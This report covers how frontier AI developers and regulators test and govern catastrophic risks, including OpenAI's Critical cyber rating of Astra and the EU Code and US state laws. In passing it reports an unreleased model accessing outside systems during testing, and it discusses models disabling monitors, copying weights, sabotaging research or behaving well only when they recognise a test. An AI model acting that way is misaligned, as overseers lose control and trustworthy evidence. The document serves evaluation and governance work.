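Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches Meta's critical level and the company can't reduce the risk. Its scenarios give evaluators something concrete to test, such as whether a small group with little skill could reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures. Microsoft chose qualitative levels because it considers the science of risk assessment too immature for fixed ones. xAI's numbers are easier for an outsider to check, but a fixed score isn't very informative if testers haven't made a serious effort to elicit the model's best performance.

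All twelve policies include deployment safeguards, and eleven include security for model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the company to eliciting a model's full capabilities, and xAI's is not one of them. For an evaluator, the missing elicitation commitments are the most worrying gap.

METR's count records only whether a policy contains an element, not how good that element is. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity vague and its Critical threshold extremely high. It also objects that the High definition depends on automation, although a model could greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automated their work. A model reached the Critical threshold less than seventeen months after OpenAI published it.

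### How OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It did so as a precaution, which its framework allows because the Safety Advisory Group can act on the evidence as a whole. A precautionary rating is somewhat inconvenient for a company, but it avoids a long argument over whether an uncertain score is high enough.

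OpenAI took about four weeks to settle the next rating. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further evaluations had led the company to believe that Astra met the threshold.

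The August statement, "cannot rule out," means that the tests failed to show the model was safe, while the September statement, "meets," is a finding that it has the dangerous ability. OpenAI had already begun tightening its controls after the weaker finding. It was right to act then, because a company that waited for proof would have kept training a Critical model in the meantime.

The news item *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI drew on public and private benchmarks and expert assessments, and that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing working attacks. If that figure is right, it is strong evidence of skill but poor evidence of the skill's upper limit, because a model that can just manage the hardest problem would get the same score as one that could do much more.

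The definition of Critical also covers more than a benchmark can measure. The model must be able to develop attacks on unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and do so "without human intervention". OpenAI can't test this by attacking real power grids and banks, so someone has to judge whether success on test systems would carry over to them. That judgment probably relied on the expert assessments. In September, OpenAI summarized that Astra could work across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", given the right tools and access. This is close to the definition, but slightly looser about human involvement.

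OpenAI then had to apply Version 2's requirement to halt until it specified safeguards for Critical models. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in mid-August it was still preparing the new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the pause covered some training of Astra and its successors while OpenAI strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment controls.

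The threshold changed the company's behavior, although the company developed the safeguards after the warning and under time pressure. A July incident, in which an unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing, also contributed to the pause, so it is hard to say how much the threshold alone would have achieved.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity. According to Axios, OpenAI also limited access to the most powerful cyber tools and acknowledged that this would block some legitimate defensive work.

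The episode pushed OpenAI towards assessing safety arguments as well as capability thresholds. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability may bring unpredicted behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced a safety case process and held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

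### What Anthropic decided about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company also found no sustained doubling in the speed of AI research and development that it could attribute to AI.

The CB-1 finding was the easiest to make. Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections in place and had promised to maintain them, so a mistaken "yes" would have little effect. It therefore didn't need a precise estimate of how much the model helps novices.

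Wrongly concluding that a model hasn't reached the CB-2 threshold could be far more serious, and that threshold leaves more to judgement. Evaluators have to compare the model with a scarce specialist in a world where people had only the AI models of 2023. They can ask experts to grade the model's answers, but no test can recreate that world. Anthropic also revised the definition in May 2026 to fit the threat better, so the finding for Opus 5.5 isn't strictly comparable with findings from before then.

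For AI research, company data largely replace a test. Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI is progressing, compare that with the normal pace, and decide how much of any difference AI caused. Under the July 2026 revision of its policy, Anthropic has not crossed the threshold if AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Suppose yearly gains would have slowed from ninefold to threefold without the tools, but the tools keep them at ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, since two years of threefold gains make one ninefold gain, but the overall trend hasn't changed.

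Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, whereas a steady trend may simply continue. This is a reasonable way to define that danger. However, AI could be doing half the work of sustaining progress, which would give it opportunities for sabotage, without meeting the research threshold, so the misalignment threshold has to cover that risk.

Anthropic had already found an earlier version of this threshold difficult to apply. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the threshold then in force, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it warned that ruling out this ability with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, although its policy did not yet require one.

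Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that policy, and a model now reaches the research threshold only if it could replace the whole research staff or double the pace of progress. Anthropic therefore no longer has to answer the question it had found hard. The change is easier to defend because the new policy keeps the useful part of the February response, reporting on sabotage risk before a model reaches the threshold.

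### Why Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, introduced on 24 February 2026, also removed the company's best-known promise. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have had to stop, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and improve the rest.

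The policy explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on every developer, so if one company pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

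Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. First, if it has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This commitment ends if Anthropic loses its significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

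"Highly capable" here covers only models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that reached CB-2 but not this threshold would trigger neither commitment, even if Anthropic's safeguards against weapons were inadequate. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it hasn't promised to.

The obvious objection is that the commitments stop applying when companies are most evenly matched, which is also when each has the most reason to cut corners. If two evenly matched developers both adopt Anthropic's wording, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to stop, and each can cite the other as the reason. Anthropic also admits that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

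On the other hand, an unconditional pledge only matters if the company would keep it even when doing so badly hurt the company. Anthropic dropped its pledge before any rival had forced the choice, which suggests that it would not have kept it under real pressure. Under the new policy, outsiders at least know what to expect. Google DeepMind takes a similar view of its most demanding security level. It recommends that level for models that can fully automate AI research, but believes the whole field must adopt it.

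Events later in 2026 partly support critics of conditional pledges. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models at some competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. A leading company can evidently stop alone for a few weeks, but these short pauses don't show whether it could stop for a year, which is the question behind Anthropic's change.

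Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. OpenAI has proposed common capability limits, with companies showing that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes each limit. According to InfoCom, OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This would give every company the same scale, which the present frameworks lack. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values would be hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different capabilities, so evaluators would still have to test each for dangerous ones.

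## Which risks have to be tested

Companies choose their own capability thresholds, but the law determines which harms those thresholds must address. California, New York and Illinois list a few kinds of catastrophe and set a minimum size for the harm. The EU's Code names four risks without a minimum size and also makes developers search for others.

### Catastrophic risk in the state laws

In SB 53, as archived by AGORA, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

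- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user.

New York defines catastrophic risk the same way California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical". A developer can therefore use one analysis of catastrophic risk for all three states.

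Whether a harm is large enough could depend on how a court interprets the words "single incident". Suppose a model working unsupervised defrauds 600,000 people of $2,000 each, for a total of $1.2 billion. That harm is large enough if the court treats the whole campaign as one incident, but each fraud is far too small if counted separately.

Lawmakers narrowed the definition late in the process. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists several exemptions among the changes made to address opposition. Under one, a fall in share value does not count as property damage. Another excludes lawful federal government activity.

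The exemption that matters most to evaluators covers information already available, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a dangerous answer on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives it too. The right comparison is with someone who has a search engine and no AI. The exemption also covers only information. A model that diagnoses a user's failed experiment from a photograph has probably given help that isn't available in a similar form on any website.

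It is less clear whether a developer has to test for every item on the list. METR interprets SB 53 as requiring large developers to assess and mitigate all of these risks. The Assembly committee's analysis describes a looser duty to explain "whether and how" they do so. However, a framework that ignored autonomous cyberattacks would be hard to reconcile with the statute's requirements for capability thresholds, so METR's interpretation is safer to follow. Anthropic, whose main policy has no cyber threshold, would need to cover such attacks in its separate compliance documents.

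### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's wide reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

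Signatories of the Code must always include four risks:

- **CBRN weapons:** helping people cause attacks or accidents with these weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling sophisticated attacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

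Developers must then look for other risks. The Code's examples include harm to public mental health, privacy, democratic processes and the environment, as well as concentration of power and sexual abuse material. They have to consider past incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office, then decide which of the risks they have identified are systemic.

Suppose a developer suspects that its chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it. This goes on the initial list as a risk to public mental health. If the chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, the developer will struggle to deny that the problem could spread at scale. It might argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities, because people grew just as attached to much weaker chatbots. If attachment increases as models get better at long, personal conversations, that argument fails, and the developer would have to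 write scenarios for the risk and evaluate the model for it, as it does for the four named risks.

A company has considerable discretion in this search and could use it to justify avoiding extra testing. However, it has to explain its identification process to the AI Office, and the Code requires signatories to interpret doubtful cases in good faith, considering the likelihood and severity of harm.

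### Where the lists differ

| Risk | State laws | The Code | Leading company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Named, for expert-level help | Named, including accidents | All three, with most detail on biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Named only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | Named, including help to human attackers | OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
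| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model | Named | Not named, but "lawlessness" is a listed source of risk | No specific threshold |
| Loss of control | Named, if the model evades its developer or user | Named | Anthropic and Google DeepMind; OpenAI in its separate governance document |
| Harmful manipulation | Not named | Named | Google DeepMind; OpenAI in its separate governance document |
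| Automated AI research | Not named | A listed source of risk, relevant to loss of control | All three |
| Other large-scale risks | Not covered | Developer must search for them | Company's choice |

The most serious difference is on cyberattacks. An attack that criminals direct themselves falls outside the states' cyber category, even if they use a model to find the flaws and however much damage it does. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools to assist their operations. The state laws cover models that help people build biological weapons, even though those people are criminals too. Lawmakers may have thought that existing criminal law was enough to deal with human hackers, but the same reasoning would exclude those models.

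An evaluation team that serves both markets should start with the Code's four risks and add autonomous crime to cover the state laws. It also needs to record how much human direction a model received in each cyber test, because the same result could count in the EU but not in California.

### Biological weapons: from quiz scores to the laboratory

Evaluators use written questions, computer-based tasks and trials with people to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. Written questions are easy enough to repeat for every model. Trials with people come closer to measuring the harm the law addresses, but they have often been very small. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies had as few as eight to ten participants. With five people in each group, one person's success changes the group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

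Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they had to produce was a laboratory type that isn't known to cause disease.

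Participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

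The AI group did somewhat better on the other results. It had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Even that difference just missed statistical significance. After the trial, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

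The models were much less useful than their benchmark scores suggested. They often produced wrong DNA sequences, and participants in both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, can't easily recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question.

### Does the trial clear the models of late 2026?

A developer releasing a model in October 2026 couldn't use this trial as evidence that AI gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons, because the trial can't support that claim even for the models it tested. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the central tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

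The main result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI raising it to 2.6 times the internet group's rate. At the upper end, about 17 novices in 100 would succeed instead of 7. By a standard sample-size formula, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is more than three times as many people as took part, and few companies could run a trial that large before every release.

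The models have also changed. Most of the trial relied on models available in June 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Assembling DNA was the only task on which the AI group did worse, and the models' mistakes contributed to its difficulties. A newer model that handles sequences correctly could remove that obstacle even if the user's manual skills don't improve. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on practical technique, but it was easier than they expected. The trial is therefore weak evidence that a lack of manual skill will keep holding novices back.

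Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, which made their work easier than a real attack. But they couldn't study between sessions and had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker would face neither limit. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

The state definition also isn't limited to novices. "Expert-level assistance" could go to someone with years of training who lacks one particular skill. A trial of beginners can't measure how much a model would help that person.

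The trial is still good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory. Under the Code, a developer could use it in the background research that signatories must gather on each risk, but it would also have to evaluate its own model. In California, the developer could report the trial's result accurately. If it also claimed that its new model gives novices no help, it would risk breaking the rule against misleading statements, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

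The uncertainty also does not prove that the new model is dangerous. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This was sensible because the companies could act without first determining how large the effect was.

### Cyberattacks and other crimes

Simple cyber tests give a model one flaw to find or exploit. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack, from finding a way in to reaching a protected system. A range is more informative because a real attacker has to get through every stage.

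Small improvements in a model's success rate at each step can greatly increase its chance of completing a whole attack. Suppose a range has 32 steps and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete the attack in about 19% of attempts (0.95^32). At 99% per step, it would complete about 72%. A low completion rate is therefore weak evidence that the next model will also fail, and evaluators should report how far each attempt got.

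Even a perfect score on a cyber range does not establish a catastrophic risk as California law defines it. The score shows that the model can break into the test network, which may have no staff watching for intruders. To connect that result to a catastrophic risk, the developer would have to estimate how many real systems have similar weaknesses and whether an attack on them could cause $1 billion in damage. An AI evaluation team may not know enough about power grids, hospitals and banks to make that estimate.

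Tests for the other crimes on the states' list would mostly be propensity evaluations. For example, testers might give a model control of payments in a simulated company, set it a sales target it can't meet honestly, and count how often it commits fraud. But murder and theft normally require intent, and the state laws include no method for judging whether a model has it. If a model sends money to the wrong account, that could be theft or a mistake. Evaluators should record the model's reasoning as well as its actions, although the reasoning may not reliably show why it acted.

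### Loss of control and automated research

Evaluators need both capability and propensity tests for loss of control, because a model that can disable its monitor or copy its weights to another computer may never try to. Some developers combine both with a review of their own safeguards in a sabotage risk report, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6.

Rare behaviour is hard to rule out. If a model never disables its monitor in 300 test runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would disable its monitor up to 10,000 times in a million similar jobs inside a company. Most of these incidents would probably do little harm, but the law focuses on any that could be catastrophic. The problem is worse if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common.

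The state and EU definitions also differ on what counts as the harm. Under the state laws, evading control is a catastrophic risk only if it could lead to mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Code treats the loss of control itself as the risk, so a signatory has to analyse it even if it has not identified a disaster that would follow.

Neither system lists automated AI research as a separate risk. The Code includes it among the capabilities that could give rise to systemic risk, and its description of loss of control covers models that create or improve AI systems on their own. A signatory should therefore use its tests of automated AI research as evidence about loss of control. If a company finds that its research has doubled in speed, it has reason to check whether people can still review the work properly, even though the speedup is not itself a legally defined harm.

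### Manipulation

Researchers can test persuasion with ordinary volunteers. They ask people for their views, let some talk to a model while others read a text by a human writer, and then ask again. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content in such experiments.

The Code's definition covers only the "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, which is narrower than persuasion. An experiment that measures only changes of opinion does not distinguish an honest argument from a convincing lie. Suppose a model shifts opinion by ten percentage points with accurate claims and by twelve when testers allow it to invent evidence. The model is highly persuasive in both cases, but only the second result shows deception. Evaluators therefore need to check whether the model's claims are true as well as count how many people it convinced.

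They also need to test long conversations and personalised messages, because the Code specifically mentions repeated exchanges and influence that people can't easily detect. Volunteers in an experiment know they are being studied and usually have little at stake, so their answers may not predict how millions of voters, or one minister under pressure, would respond to a months-long campaign.

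## When evaluations must be run and how their results decide a release

After choosing which risks to test for, a developer has to decide when to test and what result would stop a release. The Code requires signatories to run quick checks during development, complete a full assessment before release, and continue monitoring afterwards. The state laws require a report at release but let the developer decide when to test.

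### Lighter tests during development

The official *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes two levels of testing. The lighter tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's full quality standards. A signatory runs them at "trigger points", which it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. It can define these by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, how much compute the model uses to answer, or which tools and permissions the model has.

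These triggers catch different changes. If a reinforcement learning run uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP over 60 days, a trigger at every 10^25 FLOP produces a test every ten days. If the company doubles the number of chips, the tests come every five days without anyone rewriting the schedule. The run would then finish in 30 days, so a monthly test would miss all of it.

Compute triggers don't help when a model gains abilities without more training, for example because staff connect it to a web browser. A sensible team would therefore also test before the first internal use and whenever the model gets powerful new tools. It would also test at regular intervals, since users may find better ways to prompt a model that hasn't changed.

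A worrying result should lead to a broader, deeper or full assessment, but the Code doesn't specify how worrying it has to be. Evaluators should set that threshold before they see any scores, because they will be tempted to explain away a bad result when a launch is close.

### The full assessment before release

A signatory must complete a full assessment before placing a model on the EU market, though it can reuse earlier work that still applies. It identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again.

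The analysis begins with background research into subjects such as past incidents and the capabilities of rival models. Evaluators then test the model, using some open-ended tests to look for behaviour nobody predicted. They use the results to model how the harm could come about and to estimate its probability and severity.

For example, a developer might worry that its model will help criminals break into company networks. It estimates that 1,000 criminal groups would try to use the model in a year. Safeguard tests suggest that its filters would stop 95% of them, leaving 50. Based on cyber range results and expert judgement, the developer thinks 2% of those 50 would carry out an attack they couldn't otherwise have managed, which is one extra attack a year. If each attack costs €20 million, the expected damage is €20 million a year.

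Evaluators can measure the 95% fairly well, but the figure of 1,000 groups is much closer to a guess. If the true number is ten times higher, so is the damage. The Code also accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", which may avoid false precision when the numbers are this uncertain. But a verbal estimate still depends on an assumption about how many people will try, so the developer should record that assumption in either case.

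### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

A signatory has to define systemic risk tiers for each of the four risks the Code names. These tiers are measurable levels of capability, similar to the thresholds in company frameworks, and the signatory can add other measures such as estimated damage. If tiers don't suit a further risk that the signatory identifies, it can use different criteria for it.

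METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might define a tier. In its cyber example, a model reaches the tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The company would need strong protection for such a model's weights before developing it, and identity checks and monitoring before releasing it. METR warns that its example safeguards may not be enough.

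For the EU, at least one tier must be higher than the one the model has reached. OpenAI's Astra has reached Critical in cybersecurity, the top level in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI needs a cyber tier above Critical. Without one, further improvements in the model's hacking ability would never trigger a new decision.

The signatory must also include a safety margin to allow for models improving after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that attackers get around. The margin should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

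Suppose the developer in the earlier example accepts a model at this tier only if the expected damage is below €50 million a year. With an estimate of €20 million, the model passes. But the developer's evaluators think that attackers will improve and that the filters may stop only 85% of groups. The remaining 150 groups would then be expected to carry out three extra attacks a year and cause €60 million in damage, so the model fails. The developer then adds identity checks that reduce the number of groups with access from 1,000 to 400. Even if the filters stop only 85% of those, the expected damage is €24 million a year, so the developer can release the model.

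The Code lets each signatory choose its own limit, such as the €50 million one, but requires it to justify that choice to the AI Office. This is the weakest part of the process, since a company could run every test well and still release a dangerous model by choosing a high limit.

A signatory must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It will therefore often have to choose its limits before it has the final test results, which makes it a little harder to fit the limits to those results. It can still change the limits later, but it must record how and why in a changelog that the AI Office can read.

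A signatory must also find a model's risks acceptable to continue developing or using it, not only to release it. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must act before proceeding, which may mean restricting the model or withdrawing it if it is already on the market.

### Forecasting the next tier

In its framework, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and must explain its assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and companies can draw on forecasts they make together. Forecasting was a main topic at the third meeting of the signatories' taskforce, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

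The forecast matters because safeguards take time to build. If a company estimates a 20% chance of reaching the next tier within six months and a 60% chance within a year, the chance at nine months is roughly 40%. If it starts today and needs nine months to build the safeguards, it has about a 40% chance of finishing too late.

OpenAI was still working out its safeguards for Critical models when Astra approached that level. A forecast would at least have forced the company to compare the likely date of reaching that level with the time it needed to finish the safeguards. They might still not have been ready in time, because predictions of AI progress are often wrong.

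### Monitoring and reassessment after release

The Code requires signatories to monitor models after release, because no one can predict everything that millions of users will do, even with a careful assessment. Signatories can collect user feedback, pay people who find flaws, search forums and known malware for signs of misuse, or analyse usage logs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories that build products on their own models must also monitor the models in those products.

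At the taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office said that evidence from real use complements testing before release but can't replace it, according to *Dispatch from Brussels*, a newsletter from the trade association techUK (Maiziere, 2026). This position is right because logs can reveal an attack method that no tester tried, but only after someone has used it.

In the cyber example, monitoring might reveal that criminals are sharing a prompt that gets past the filters. If the filters now stop only 60% of the 400 groups, 160 get help and the expected damage rises to €64 million. That is above the developer's limit, so the developer has to fix the filters or restrict access.

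The developer could find this in its own logs only if it runs the model on its own servers. If it publishes the model's weights, other people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they ask. The developer then has to rely on public sources and reports from outsiders, and it can't recall the copies. Its assessment before release therefore needs a larger safety margin.

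A signatory must also do a new full assessment if any of several other events seriously undermines the case for accepting the risk. These include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident involving a similar model. Better testing methods can also undermine the case. If researchers find a way to double models' scores on a cyber test, a signatory may have to retest a model that hasn't changed. If the signatory's own change to a model triggers the new assessment, the signatory must finish it before releasing the changed model.

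A signatory's most capable models also need an updated assessment at least every six months. There are exceptions, for example if the model and its tools haven't changed or the company will release a more capable model within a month.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office's first formal information requests, in late August 2026, covered monitoring after release as well as safety testing. Developers should therefore expect to produce evidence that they monitor their models after release.

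### Timing under the state laws

California's law, which New York and Illinois largely follow, has no equivalent of this cycle and doesn't specify how often to test. It requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The transparency report is due when the developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one.

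| Event | The Code | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Training reaches a new stage | Lighter tests at trigger points the signatory chooses | Tests only if the developer's framework promises them |
| Extensive internal use | Signatory must find the risk acceptable | Framework must explain how the developer reviews the risk |
| Release | Full assessment | Report on any assessments made under the framework |
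| Change to a released model | New full assessment if the change undermines the earlier case | New report if the modification is substantial |
| Six months after the last report | Updated assessment for the most capable models, with exceptions | No fixed date for retesting |

The developer must also explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, which gives it considerable control over what counts. Suppose a developer lets a released model operate a user's computer without retraining the model. The new access could require a full assessment under the Code, but under the state laws, a developer whose framework counts only retraining as a modification could argue that it owes no new report. That would be a poor definition, because access to a computer can make a model far more dangerous than another month of training would.

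A developer in both markets should follow the Code's testing schedule and include the same events in its definition of a substantial modification. It would then need only one process to decide when to reassess a model.

### When a rival has already released a dangerous model

Some company frameworks contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets the developer accept more risk from its own model because comparable models are already available.

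OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce it publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic and Meta also take rivals' models into account in their policies.

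The companies' main reason is that one developer's safeguards achieve less when attackers can use another model. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, strict filters mostly inconvenience honest users.

The Code accepts this reasoning in one narrow case, exempting a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

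The reasoning is more dangerous when developers apply it to release. Suppose a reckless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%. Each later model of the same kind adds only 0.2 percentage points, because most people who want to misuse one already can. Five developers that each accept up to 0.25 points of added risk could all release their models. Together they would raise the chance to 3%, adding as much risk as the reckless release did, although each stayed within its limit.

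It is also hard to prove that a rival's model is equally dangerous. A developer can test its own model without refusals but may have only public access to the rival's. Weak answers from the rival's model could mean that it lacks the ability or that its safeguards work.

According to Maiziere, the AI Office accepted marginal-risk clauses at the July meeting, but only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards on both evidence and procedure. Maiziere thinks this narrows the clauses considerably. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the position in similar terms. OpenAI's clause already has some safeguards of this kind, since it requires rigorous confirmation and a public announcement.

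The German trade publication Digital Magazin reports that a developer must also document which rival model it is using for comparison and which tests it will still perform. Neither Maiziere nor CADE mentions this requirement, so it may be the publication's own interpretation. Digital Magazin also reports that the AI Office has not settled on a method for judging these claims.

An evaluation team should therefore assess its model in full even if the company hopes to rely on such a clause. It should report both the model's total risk and the risk it adds to what rivals have already caused. If the AI Office rejects the comparison, the company will still have the evidence it needs for an ordinary acceptance decision.

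### Testing before training and internal use

An assessment just before release is too late to prevent harm inside the company. A model may act on real computers during training, and staff may give it access to code and internal systems months before customers can use it.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would require structured safety documentation, and eventually a full safety case, before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Justifying continued training is harder than justifying a release because nobody can yet test the model the run will produce. Evaluators can test the latest saved version, estimate how much it might improve, and check whether the training environment would contain it if it misbehaved. For example, they might show that neither expert hackers nor the current model could break out. That evidence weakens as the new model gets better at hacking, so the safety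 case should specify when to stop and test again, such as after another 10^25 FLOP.

METR's draft framework applies the idea to internal use. It covers models that succeed half the time on machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or that more than double researchers' speed. Before using such a model internally, a company would need a safety case that the model won't sabotage its work or cause an unsafe acceleration in AI progress. A governance board and an outside organisation would both have to approve the safety case. Outside approval is useful because the people writing the case may badly want to use the model.

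Concerns about a model's behaviour can also stop a release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for loss of control, so OpenAI couldn't have based the decision on one. The company used good judgement, but the missing threshold is a gap in the framework. If future managers ignored a similar result, outsiders would find it harder to show that the company had broken a commitment.

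Holding back a release doesn't make the model safe for the company's own staff to use, so developers need to decide on internal access separately.

Six companies voluntarily agreed, under an accord with the White House, to announce by 31 December 2026 how they will monitor alignment and prevent models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

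### Who makes the decision

The Code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. It also describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume adequate if it suits the risks involved.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the Code's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board committee or independent body |
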